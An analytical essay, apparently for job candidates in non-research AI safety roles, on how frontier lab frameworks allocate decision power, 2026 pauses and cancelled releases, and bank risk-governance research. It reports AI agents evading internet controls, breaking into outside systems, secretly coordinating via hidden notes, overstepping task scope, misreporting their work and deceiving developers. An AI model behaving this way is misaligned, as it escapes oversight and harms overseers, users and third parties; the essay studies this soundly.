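Whoever judges whether a model has crossed a threshold holds much of the power in a framework, because the stricter rules apply only after that. Anthropic had to make this judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company needed a written case showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised at an earlier launch to do so for stronger models.

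Version 3.4 defines the threshold in more detail. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is both twice as fast as expected and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. Reasonable people could disagree about almost every part of this definition. A policy specialist who helps decide whether the threshold has been met may therefore have more influence than a colleague who has a formal right to block launches, but only after someone else has made that decision.

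The table sets out the decisions described so far. "Ask" marks points that a candidate should raise with the company.

| Decision | Who proposes or recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release a frontier model | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee oversees; one press report gives it the final say |
| OpenAI: pause a run after a serious security alert | Monitoring system raises the alert | Safety, security and research teams | Ask |
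| OpenAI: publish a safety incident | Any employee | Safety Advisory Group, if staff disagree | Ask |
| OpenAI: change the governance framework | Advisory group, executives, named senior posts | Legal department runs the process | Two boards oversee material changes |
| Anthropic: respond to a safeguard missing before launch | Program manager reports it | The policy's owners | Ask |
| Anthropic: choose outside reviewers of Risk Reports | The company | Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | Ask |
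| Anthropic: change the Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff, through internal review | Board | Ask |

A candidate for a job at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI can fill in the same columns from that company's framework. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. METR's comparison of these policies lists "accountability" as a common element, but defines it as an intention to have internal and external oversight, and stresses that each policy is unique. Such an intention does not by itself give anyone the right to make a decision. The relevant passages name a post or committee and use a verb such as "approve" or "reject" to describe what it can do.

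### What the rules leave out

Rules that apply at release don't cover what a model does before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that pre-deployment testing does not catch systems that misbehave during training or internal use. It compared AI developers with labs that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anything leaves the building.

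An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports the argument. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the main cause was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An absolute veto over launches could not have prevented the incident, because it did not involve a launch.

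Anthropic's policy addresses internal use more directly than many release rules do. One of its four capability thresholds covers AI systems that staff rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, a risk Anthropic expects to arise first inside AI companies. For the most advanced systems, the policy also recommends internal usage rules that nobody could get around, "up to and including the company's CEO". That would be an unusual limit on the person who normally has the last word, but it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to adopt on its own.

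Product features mostly fall outside these documents. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons, including biological and chemical ones. A feature that made a chatbot more emotionally absorbing for teenagers would probably not trigger a hard rule under either. The people who review such features may have plenty of influence, but it has to come from the company's ordinary product process, which outsiders cannot see.

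OpenAI "may from time to time" run a less demanding evaluation of an updated model to see whether it needs more safeguards or a revised safety report. Every six months, the company also checks whether the report on its most capable models needs updating, but it considers an update unnecessary if a more capable model is due in less than a month. This exception avoids duplicate work, but staff who want to reopen an old safety judgment may be told to wait for the next model. A candidate who would work mainly on updates should ask which of them, if any, go to the Safety Advisory Group.

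The other gap is in deadlines, because OpenAI's governance framework sets a time limit for publishing changes to itself but no minimum time for testing a model. Short tests tend to make a model look safer because evaluators have less time to find out what it can do, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A reviewer who has no right to block a launch can therefore lose an argument simply because the test that would have supported their case wasn't finished.

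Written deadlines are not always binding, as Anthropic's record shows. In its 2024 review of its compliance with its policy, Anthropic reported finishing one set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit and said the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the limit to six months. The explanation is reasonable and three days hardly matter, but staff who rely on a deadline should know that the company changed this one after missing it.

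### How durable the powers are

Anthropic made a much larger change in 2026. According to GovAI, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from before the 2026 rewrite, allowed some delay in adding safeguards. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

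Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Version 3.4 keeps this division. For novel biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model, which would probably require "SL4" security, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less sophisticated weapons, extended to more kinds of use.

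Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

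OpenAI's requirements have an exception for when a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI's requirements apply by default, while Anthropic's stricter commitments begin only once it is confident that competitors are meeting the same standard. A safety manager at OpenAI can therefore ask leaders to show that the exception applies. One at Anthropic who wants the stricter standard would have to show that competitors are meeting it, which is hard to do from outside those companies.

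In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. This is a real power, but it belongs to the company's leaders. Under the policy's 2023 wording, a program manager could tell them that missing protections obliged the company to stop. Now the manager often has to persuade them that stopping is wise, at a time when a competitor may be about to release something.

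Anthropic's argument is strong against a promise to pause indefinitely regardless of what others do. It is weaker against shorter or limited pauses, because a delay of a few weeks would rarely leave a leading developer unable to do research. Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 are some evidence of this. The company halted one kind of training on models intended for release for two weeks in the summer, and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It chose both pauses itself after security failures, so they show that a leading company can withstand a brief stop, but they are little evidence of whether it could withstand a year-long one.

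Christiano's statement supports a similar conclusion, though it does not discuss Anthropic's revision. Christiano thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, but that leading developers also have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing down when necessary. Anthropic's policy does not rule out slowing down unilaterally, but no longer guarantees it.

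Other critics think that companies should not hold this power at all. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's. Jackson expected commercial incentives to push companies towards release, and rivals to take advantage of anyone's delay. Anthropic's own diagnosis is similar, and it also thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. The disagreement is about what a company owes the public until they do. Jackson's argument suggests that voluntary promises were never very reliable, in which case Anthropic gave up less than it seems. But employees can hold their leaders to a public promise, even if outsiders should not rely on it.

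Anthropic replaced the old promise with new public documents. Besides the Risk Reports, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and says it will publicly grade its own progress. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff responsible for a goal may find it easier to get resources for their work. But if the company misses a goal, the consequence is a poor grade, whereas under the earlier policy a missing safeguard could have stopped a launch.

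OpenAI's recent changes have gone in the other direction. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before employees use the model outside the research environment and another before its release to outsiders, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The review before employee use is probably the most important addition for non-research staff, because a model that passes it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage and that the board committee oversees them. Here too, "may" leaves open whether the group examines every decision or very few.

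The company also described a better way to carry out a decision to stop, a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, whether or not the researchers' own programs include an off switch. If the Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models stops. Another safeguard is meant to pause work automatically when a model reaches the internet. In the September incident, according to 爱范儿, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do. A candidate for an incident response job should ask who may order a stop and whether that person needs permission first.

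These practices may be less durable than they look. In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together, and in late September it was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training. The 30-day rule on publishing changes applies to the governance framework, so OpenAI could drop a practice without announcing it if the practice is described only in a post on its website. Someone who takes a job because of the new reviews should ask whether those reviews are in a framework yet and, if not, who could end them.

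## What happened when launches were contested

In 2026 OpenAI called off one release, slowed another and twice stopped training its strongest models, while Anthropic restricted the release of its most cyber-capable model. These cases show what leaders did when a safety concern threatened a schedule, which a framework cannot show. They show less about the influence of any one job, because the companies described their concerns in some detail but rarely named the people who argued for or against stopping.

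### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

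Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that one covered staying within the scope the user had authorised. The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways. The other covered reporting its work to users, and the model did not always give a true account of what it had done. The two faults are more dangerous together, because a user can correct a model that oversteps if it admits what it did, and misreporting does limited damage if the model stays within its task.

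OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to Gangwar. Neither Gangwar nor Kanchwala says who made the final decision. Normally the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and company leaders would decide, but it is unclear whether any written rule required them to stop the release. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas Jain's two areas concern how it behaves. If leaders stopped the release without being obliged to, that is encouraging for staff who have to rely on persuasion.

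As an immediate result, OpenAI had no GPT-6.1 to show at its annual developer conference the next day. "Scrapped" is a little strong, though. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, and Jackson noted that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. The company lost a launch date and some work but kept the base model, which was the most reusable part.

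It is unknown whether OpenAI set the standard for release before the results came in, how far the model fell short of it, and whether anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway. The last question matters most to a candidate. If everyone agreed not to release the model as soon as they saw the scores, the case shows that the company tests for deception and takes the results seriously, but not that a safety manager can win an argument there.

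### The August pause

OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown it announced on 18 August. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which also reached four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI staff later said that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand and left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The second was evidence that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

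OpenAI credited the finding about Astra to internal evaluations and expert assessments. Concern about the break-in also seems to have spread among its researchers. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said they were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread and long-running than they had first thought.

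OpenAI did not say in its announcement who decided to pause. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the pause as the company keeping its word, while chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research vice president Amelia Glaese explained it to reporters. Unlike the GPT-6.1 case, this one involved a written rule. Forlini reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the critical threshold so that it could work out further safeguards. Someone still had to judge that Astra might have reached the threshold, but after that, staff who wanted to slow down could cite that commitment.

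The pause consisted of several measures of different lengths. Straight after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after that, and eWeek found no date for it to resume. OpenAI also stopped Astra work that fell short of the new security standard, and gave safety and alignment research priority in the new, more secure environments. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

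The cause of all this is uncertain, despite the two stated reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its announcement named the incident first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, guessed that heavier use of reinforcement learning had made misbehaviour so visible that the company could no longer ignore it. On that reading, the company acted mainly because of how the models behaved, and safety staff would have found it much harder to get the same pause six months earlier.

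### The September pause

The September pause came after an automated monitor caught a research model contacting an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had checked its fixes and tried harder to break them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment training. The public accounts do not identify who ordered the pause.

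Outsiders cannot easily tell what caused this pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were also pressing the company to slow down. This timing suggests a response to bad publicity, but OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the chatbot incident five days earlier. The incident may have led OpenAI to stop, and the publicity may have affected when it stopped or how it explained the decision.

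OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. It has also described a smaller pause, in which it withdrew a model built for long tasks from employees after the model caused incidents in internal use. It then turned the observed failures into tests and rebuilt the safeguards. This may be the most promising pattern for non-research staff. An incident manager who records a failure well enough for others to build a test from it can affect every later model that has to pass that test, without having to win an argument about a launch date.

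### Restricted releases

A company worried about a model can also release it to fewer people. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, whose capabilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) recounts. In June 2026 it released a safer version. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The concern was plainly the model's skill at cyberattack. The public record is less clear about who first proposed the restrictions, who approved them and whether anyone at Anthropic had wanted a general release, so the case offers little evidence about the influence of its safeguards staff.

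OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning about the model's cyber capabilities. The release went first to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. Nobody outside the company can calculate how long the safety concern delayed the launch, because OpenAI had not published a planned launch date.

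A restricted launch gives non-research staff more to do than a decision to ship or wait. Someone has to decide which customers qualify, what they may do, and what evidence would justify wider access. Usage policy and enforcement staff know more about these questions than most executives. Staff may also find it easier to win a restricted release than a full delay, because the company can still earn money and learn from early users.

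### Work that went ahead

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite known dangers. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to apply to ordinary use. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, thought the finding was concerning because the model was uncertain and also attacked targets it had described as real.

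The institute published this about the model already on sale on the same day that OpenAI confirmed it was holding back the next one for being worse on scope and honesty. OpenAI may have held back only the newer model because it was comparing each model with its predecessor, at least informally. A reviewer can easily explain a regression to a busy executive. It is harder to argue that the models have always been too dangerous, because that implies the company should also withdraw something it already sells. If so, staff have a better chance of stopping a model that is worse than the last one than of raising the general standard.

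Anthropic faced a similar question in August but, unlike OpenAI, did not pause. Its models had also got into outside systems during tests, although they had not broken out of containment, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It may have been right, since stronger safeguards can make a pause unnecessary. It is unknown whether anyone on its policy or safeguards staff argued for a pause, so a candidate for one of those jobs has good reason to ask.

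### Working out what caused a delay

When a company delays a model in the name of safety, its safety staff may have caused the delay. Or an executive may have already wanted to delay it, reporters may have embarrassed the company, lawyers may have feared another incident, or the product may not have been ready. All of these explanations fit the cancellation of GPT-6.1 to some extent.

A product manager who cared nothing about catastrophic risk might still have voted to wait, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. Altman had also backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and would have looked foolish releasing a more deceptive model a few weeks later. Another incident would have been very hard to defend while the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in and Australian officials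 had only just learned that in June an OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on a government health statistics site.

Legal risk does not always favour caution. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposal helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. A lawyer might therefore be comfortable with a delay the company chose alone but not with one it had discussed with a rival.

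Some people will suspect a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson takes this seriously but points out that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The faults OpenAI admitted to also make a stunt seem less likely, because a company advertising its power would probably rather call its model "too capable" than say it "does not tell users the truth about its work".

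Dahl's measure of power is hard to apply when a decision has several possible causes. Suppose the test scores, the fear of another Senate hearing and the objections of product managers would each have been enough to stop GPT-6.1. The release would still have stopped without any one of them, so none of the three made a difference on its own. That is absurd as a description of the three together, because they did stop the release, but it is a fair warning to an individual reviewer. Someone who argued well for a delay that had three other sufficient causes did useful work but did not change the outcome that month.

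Delays during a scandal are therefore poor evidence of what safety staff can achieve in ordinary times. Better evidence comes from quiet periods, when the company is not under political scrutiny and the model works well for paying customers. Outsiders are least likely to hear about these cases, because the press rarely reports that a launch slipped by nine days after a memo.

The research and testing staff deserve more credit than this suggests, since leaders could not have responded to GPT-6.1's scores if nobody had measured them. Personal standing may have mattered less. In August, Axios listed Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, among OpenAI's recent departures, so Jain had probably not held the post for long when the company cancelled the release. This is mildly encouraging for newcomers because it suggests that sound test results can influence a decision without years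 of accumulated goodwill. Public sources show no comparable contribution from a launch reviewer, policy manager or framework manager. People in those jobs may have assembled the case that leaders read, but outsiders cannot tell.

Dated documents could show more about why the company waited. A written recommendation that predates the press coverage would be evidence against publicity as the cause, and a launch plan marked ready would be evidence that the product was finished. It would be even more useful to know how long a delay the safety staff requested. If they wanted three months and got four weeks, the shortfall would be more informative about their influence than the delay itself.

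### Does competition cap what an insider can do?

On 8 October 2026, ten days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers. Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern deep learning, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the industry's race was defeating its own safety work. Bengio did not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

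1. No company and no country is prepared to build much more capable AI safely.
2. Each leading American company nevertheless believes that it must get there before the others, and that the United States must get there before China. Shareholders and the pursuit of profit add to the pressure.
3. Safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and it does not slow the race enough.
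4. Chief executives speak publicly about the danger and say they have a choice, but do not act like people who believe it.
5. Governments are not on track to regulate in time.
6. People who put safety first should therefore leave, and work on safer AI outside the race.

The fourth point leads to the last through an unstated assumption that if competition constrains even a chief executive, a policy manager several levels below can hardly expect to do better. Bengio supports the pessimism by citing the United States' 1946 offer to place atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

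The 2026 cases mainly concern the third and fourth points, and they count against any strong version of either. OpenAI paused in August although Anthropic had just said that it did not need to. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for many of the same customers, yet only OpenAI paused in August. Competition alone cannot explain that difference. The people in charge had some freedom to decide, so anyone who could influence them had some room to affect the decision.

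Bengio also does not claim that competition makes restraint impossible. The letter rejects the companies' reasons for racing and repeats that "we have a choice in front of us". If leaders can choose, an adviser might help them choose better, which weakens the conclusion. The letter makes a good case that insiders have not done enough so far, but it does not show that they cannot.

A weaker version of this argument is that competition may allow a company to delay for weeks but not for a year, and to fix a particular fault but not to question whether to build the next model. None of the OpenAI cases contradicts this, and Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unconditional promise to pause supports it, since the company explicitly gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that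 staying in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". A job in which someone can secure only short pauses may be worth very little to a person who believes that only a long one would be safe.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the race a different justification. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki said the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents, but that this must not excuse recklessness. This argument is harder for a safety manager to answer than a purely commercial one, because it implies that delay is also a safety risk. It is also convenient for a company that sells such models, and a manager could reasonably ask which defensive uses a particular delay would hold up.

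#### The case for staying

Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does. The concern about GPT-6.1, for example, arose in internal tests of an unreleased model, so nobody without access could have raised it. A regulator or journalist would have learned of the deception only after customers had the model, unless OpenAI had chosen to share it for testing.

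Employees who stay also keep the option of leaving. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If leaders share that fear, employees who might leave have some power over them. A public letter urging employees to resign could strengthen that power, but they lose it once they do resign. The threat of leaving works best for people the company would struggle to replace, which probably describes a leading researcher better than the average program manager.

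The letter is a recruitment appeal as well as an argument. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio's interest is no reason to dismiss his argument, especially as he discloses it, but LawZero isn't an equally good alternative for every reader. Researchers could continue similar work there, while an enforcement manager whose value comes from catching misuse of a product with a huge number of users would have to find a different kind of job.

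So the letter should matter most to people whose work makes models more capable, or who have long pressed for changes without winning any. It is less persuasive for someone who can influence a specific decision, such as the conditions of a restricted release. Bengio quotes a former Anthropic employee's description of colleagues who accept the race as inevitable and simply make their own work as safe as possible. A candidate who expects to think that way should probably take the warning seriously.

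### Do companies delay only when it is cheap?

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. These expenses are small for a company of OpenAI's size, and most of the money goes to safeguards rather than delays.

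How much a company loses by delaying a launch depends on what else it has to sell. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before. Customers who stayed still had very recent products, and the base model was not wasted. When training stopped in August, products for customers carried on as usual. OpenAI would have lost much more from the same delay if its newest model had been a year old and a rival had just overtaken it.

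OpenAI's hold on its largest training run is the best evidence that the company sometimes delays even when doing so hurts its business. The hold had no announced end date, and it affected future models at a time when the company was trying to stay ahead. Cancelling a model the day before a developer conference is also some evidence, because it was embarrassing. But OpenAI has not published how much either decision hurt it, and leaders may have expected a release followed by another incident to do more harm. If so, they were choosing the less damaging option for the company, even though the delay was damaging too.

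Safety staff probably win more often when their requests would disrupt the business less, though this doesn't decide every case. An executive gives up little by accepting a fix that takes engineers two weeks, but waiting for a year of research would mean giving up the company's position in the market. A launch reviewer can therefore have more influence by finding problems early, when they are easier to fix, and by proposing a restriction where a request to stop the launch would fail. Safety staff's influence will be seriously tested when a model is profitable, honest with its users and ahead of its rivals, but endangers only people who are not customers. GPT-6 Astra came closest to this in 2026, and OpenAI released it in stages within four weeks of the warning.

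## Reporting lines and independence

Most people in non-research safety jobs take a concern to their own manager, who decides whether it goes further. The same manager usually sets their priorities, writes their performance review and has a say in whether they keep the job. Two launch reviewers with identical duties can therefore have very different influence if one reports to the head of product and the other to the head of safety.

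### What a manager controls

Much of a manager's power over a safety job comes from controlling information. The manager may forward launch plans or forget to, and can pass a worrying memo upwards or send it back for more evidence. Control over priorities can be just as effective. A product chief who thinks safety tests take too long can prevent one without forbidding it, by giving the tester other work.

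Pay, promotion and dismissal influence staff more slowly, and a manager may never need to mention them. A reviewer who saw a colleague's promotion stall after a long fight over a launch will probably think twice before starting another. The "rule of anticipated reactions" applies here too, but here it makes safety staff more cautious about objecting.

Rank is easy to confuse with independence. A vice president of safety who reports to the head of product has little independence from product despite the title, while a junior auditor who reports to a board committee has much more. A person can also be independent of one executive but not another. A safety head who reports to the chief executive can stand up to the product chief, but may struggle to oppose an autumn launch that the chief executive has personally promised investors.

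Many companies give one person two managers. The main manager (the "solid line") decides pay and dismissal, while the secondary one (the "dotted line") receives reports and may comment on the performance review. US banking law has a version of this. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), this officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The law requires the committee to meet at least once a quarter, but the chief executive may see the officer every day, so the two lines need not carry equal weight. A candidate with two prospective managers can find out which is the main one by asking who would decide on a raise.

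### One concern under three managers

Suppose an AI company is adding long-term memory to its chatbot, and a launch reviewer finds that users can get around the self-harm filter by building up a story over several conversations. Engineers need five weeks to fix it. The reviewer might fare differently depending on which part of the company they work in.

In the product department, the reviewer attends the weekly planning meeting and spots the problem eight weeks before launch. The manager assigns two engineers, who finish in time, and nobody outside the team hears about it. This is a good outcome and probably a common one. But if the fix needed ten weeks, the reviewer would have to ask the manager, whose bonus depends on the launch date, for a delay. If the manager refused, the reviewer could appeal to someone more senior or drop the matter.

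In the legal or policy department, the reviewer hears about the feature three weeks before launch, when the product team asks for approval. The manager wants to know which law or published commitment the company might break. If the reviewer can name one, the concern can move quickly, because the chief executive usually listens to the company's top lawyer. If the harm is serious but lawful, the concern may end up as a paragraph under "reputational risk". It helps a reviewer here to learn to connect a danger to a specific duty, though this does not work for every danger.

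Under a safety head with direct access to the board, the reviewer may learn of the feature only two weeks before launch. Their manager agrees that the problem is serious and asks the product chief for a delay. If the product chief refuses, the safety head can go to the chief executive and then to the board. The directors would soon lose patience with a safety head who did this every month, so the safety head would more likely accept a compromise, such as launching without memory for teenagers. The product chief has a reason to offer one because the safety head could take the dispute higher.

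### What happened at banks

The best statistical evidence on these arrangements comes from banks, because the financial crisis tested many banks at once and their public filings included some information about who oversaw risk.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared whom US banks' risk chiefs reported to in 2006 with the banks' share returns between July 2007 and December 2008. They had data on reporting lines for 85 mostly large banks, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other characteristics, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk chief reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Profits showed the same pattern.

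A seat on the executive board, by contrast, made no detectable difference to share returns. This is the clearest sign in the banking research that independence is distinct from rank and may matter more.

The samples were tiny. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk chief who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If the shares of one of those six banks had done 60 points better, the group's average would have risen by ten points. The comparison group also mixes at least 20 banks that had a risk chief on the executive board, who presumably reported to someone else, such as the head of finance, with banks that had no such executive. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so the recommendation that risk chiefs should rank alongside chief executives was convenient for him, although the figures do not depend on it.

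Aebi and his co-authors also found that having a board risk committee was associated with lower returns unless the committee met often. Their estimates imply a break-even point of six or seven meetings a year, but the average committee met about four times. A safety head who sees directors only during a slot at a quarterly meeting may have less access to them than the organisation chart suggests.

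Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used a longer period and a broader measure. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007, and scored each one's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive
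- whether they were among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between a typical bank and a fairly strong one) was associated with a tail risk of about 4.4% the following year, or about 4.1% when they compared each bank only with itself at other times. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

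Ellul and Yerramilli's study is useful evidence that strong risk management goes with smaller losses. Its risk management score does not include reporting lines, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence about them. Four of the score's six parts cover whether a bank has a chief risk officer and that officer's rank and pay. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis seemed to come mainly from the committee's quality.

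#### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in their data. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. That looks more like a lasting difference in culture than a sensible response to losses.

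Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the effect of risk management from that of a bank's culture. They predicted each bank's risk management score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The predicted scores were still linked to lower losses, and because a bank's own culture should not affect what its peers did, this link is more likely to be causal. The method depends on the peers' changes having no other connection with the bank's later losses, which is plausible but hard to check, and they conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

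The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better test, because it made banks appoint risk officers whether they wanted them or not. Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to create the posts with banks that already had them, and banks just above the law's size thresholds with banks just below. Neither a risk committee nor a risk officer reduced risk in either comparison, and there was weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Bank risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

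This result suggests that creating a post is not enough, but it is less informative about independence. The researchers could not tell from public filings whether an officer really reported to both the chief executive and the committee, so they recorded only whether the officer existed. Banks also had until 2015 to comply, which left little time to observe an effect at those that waited.

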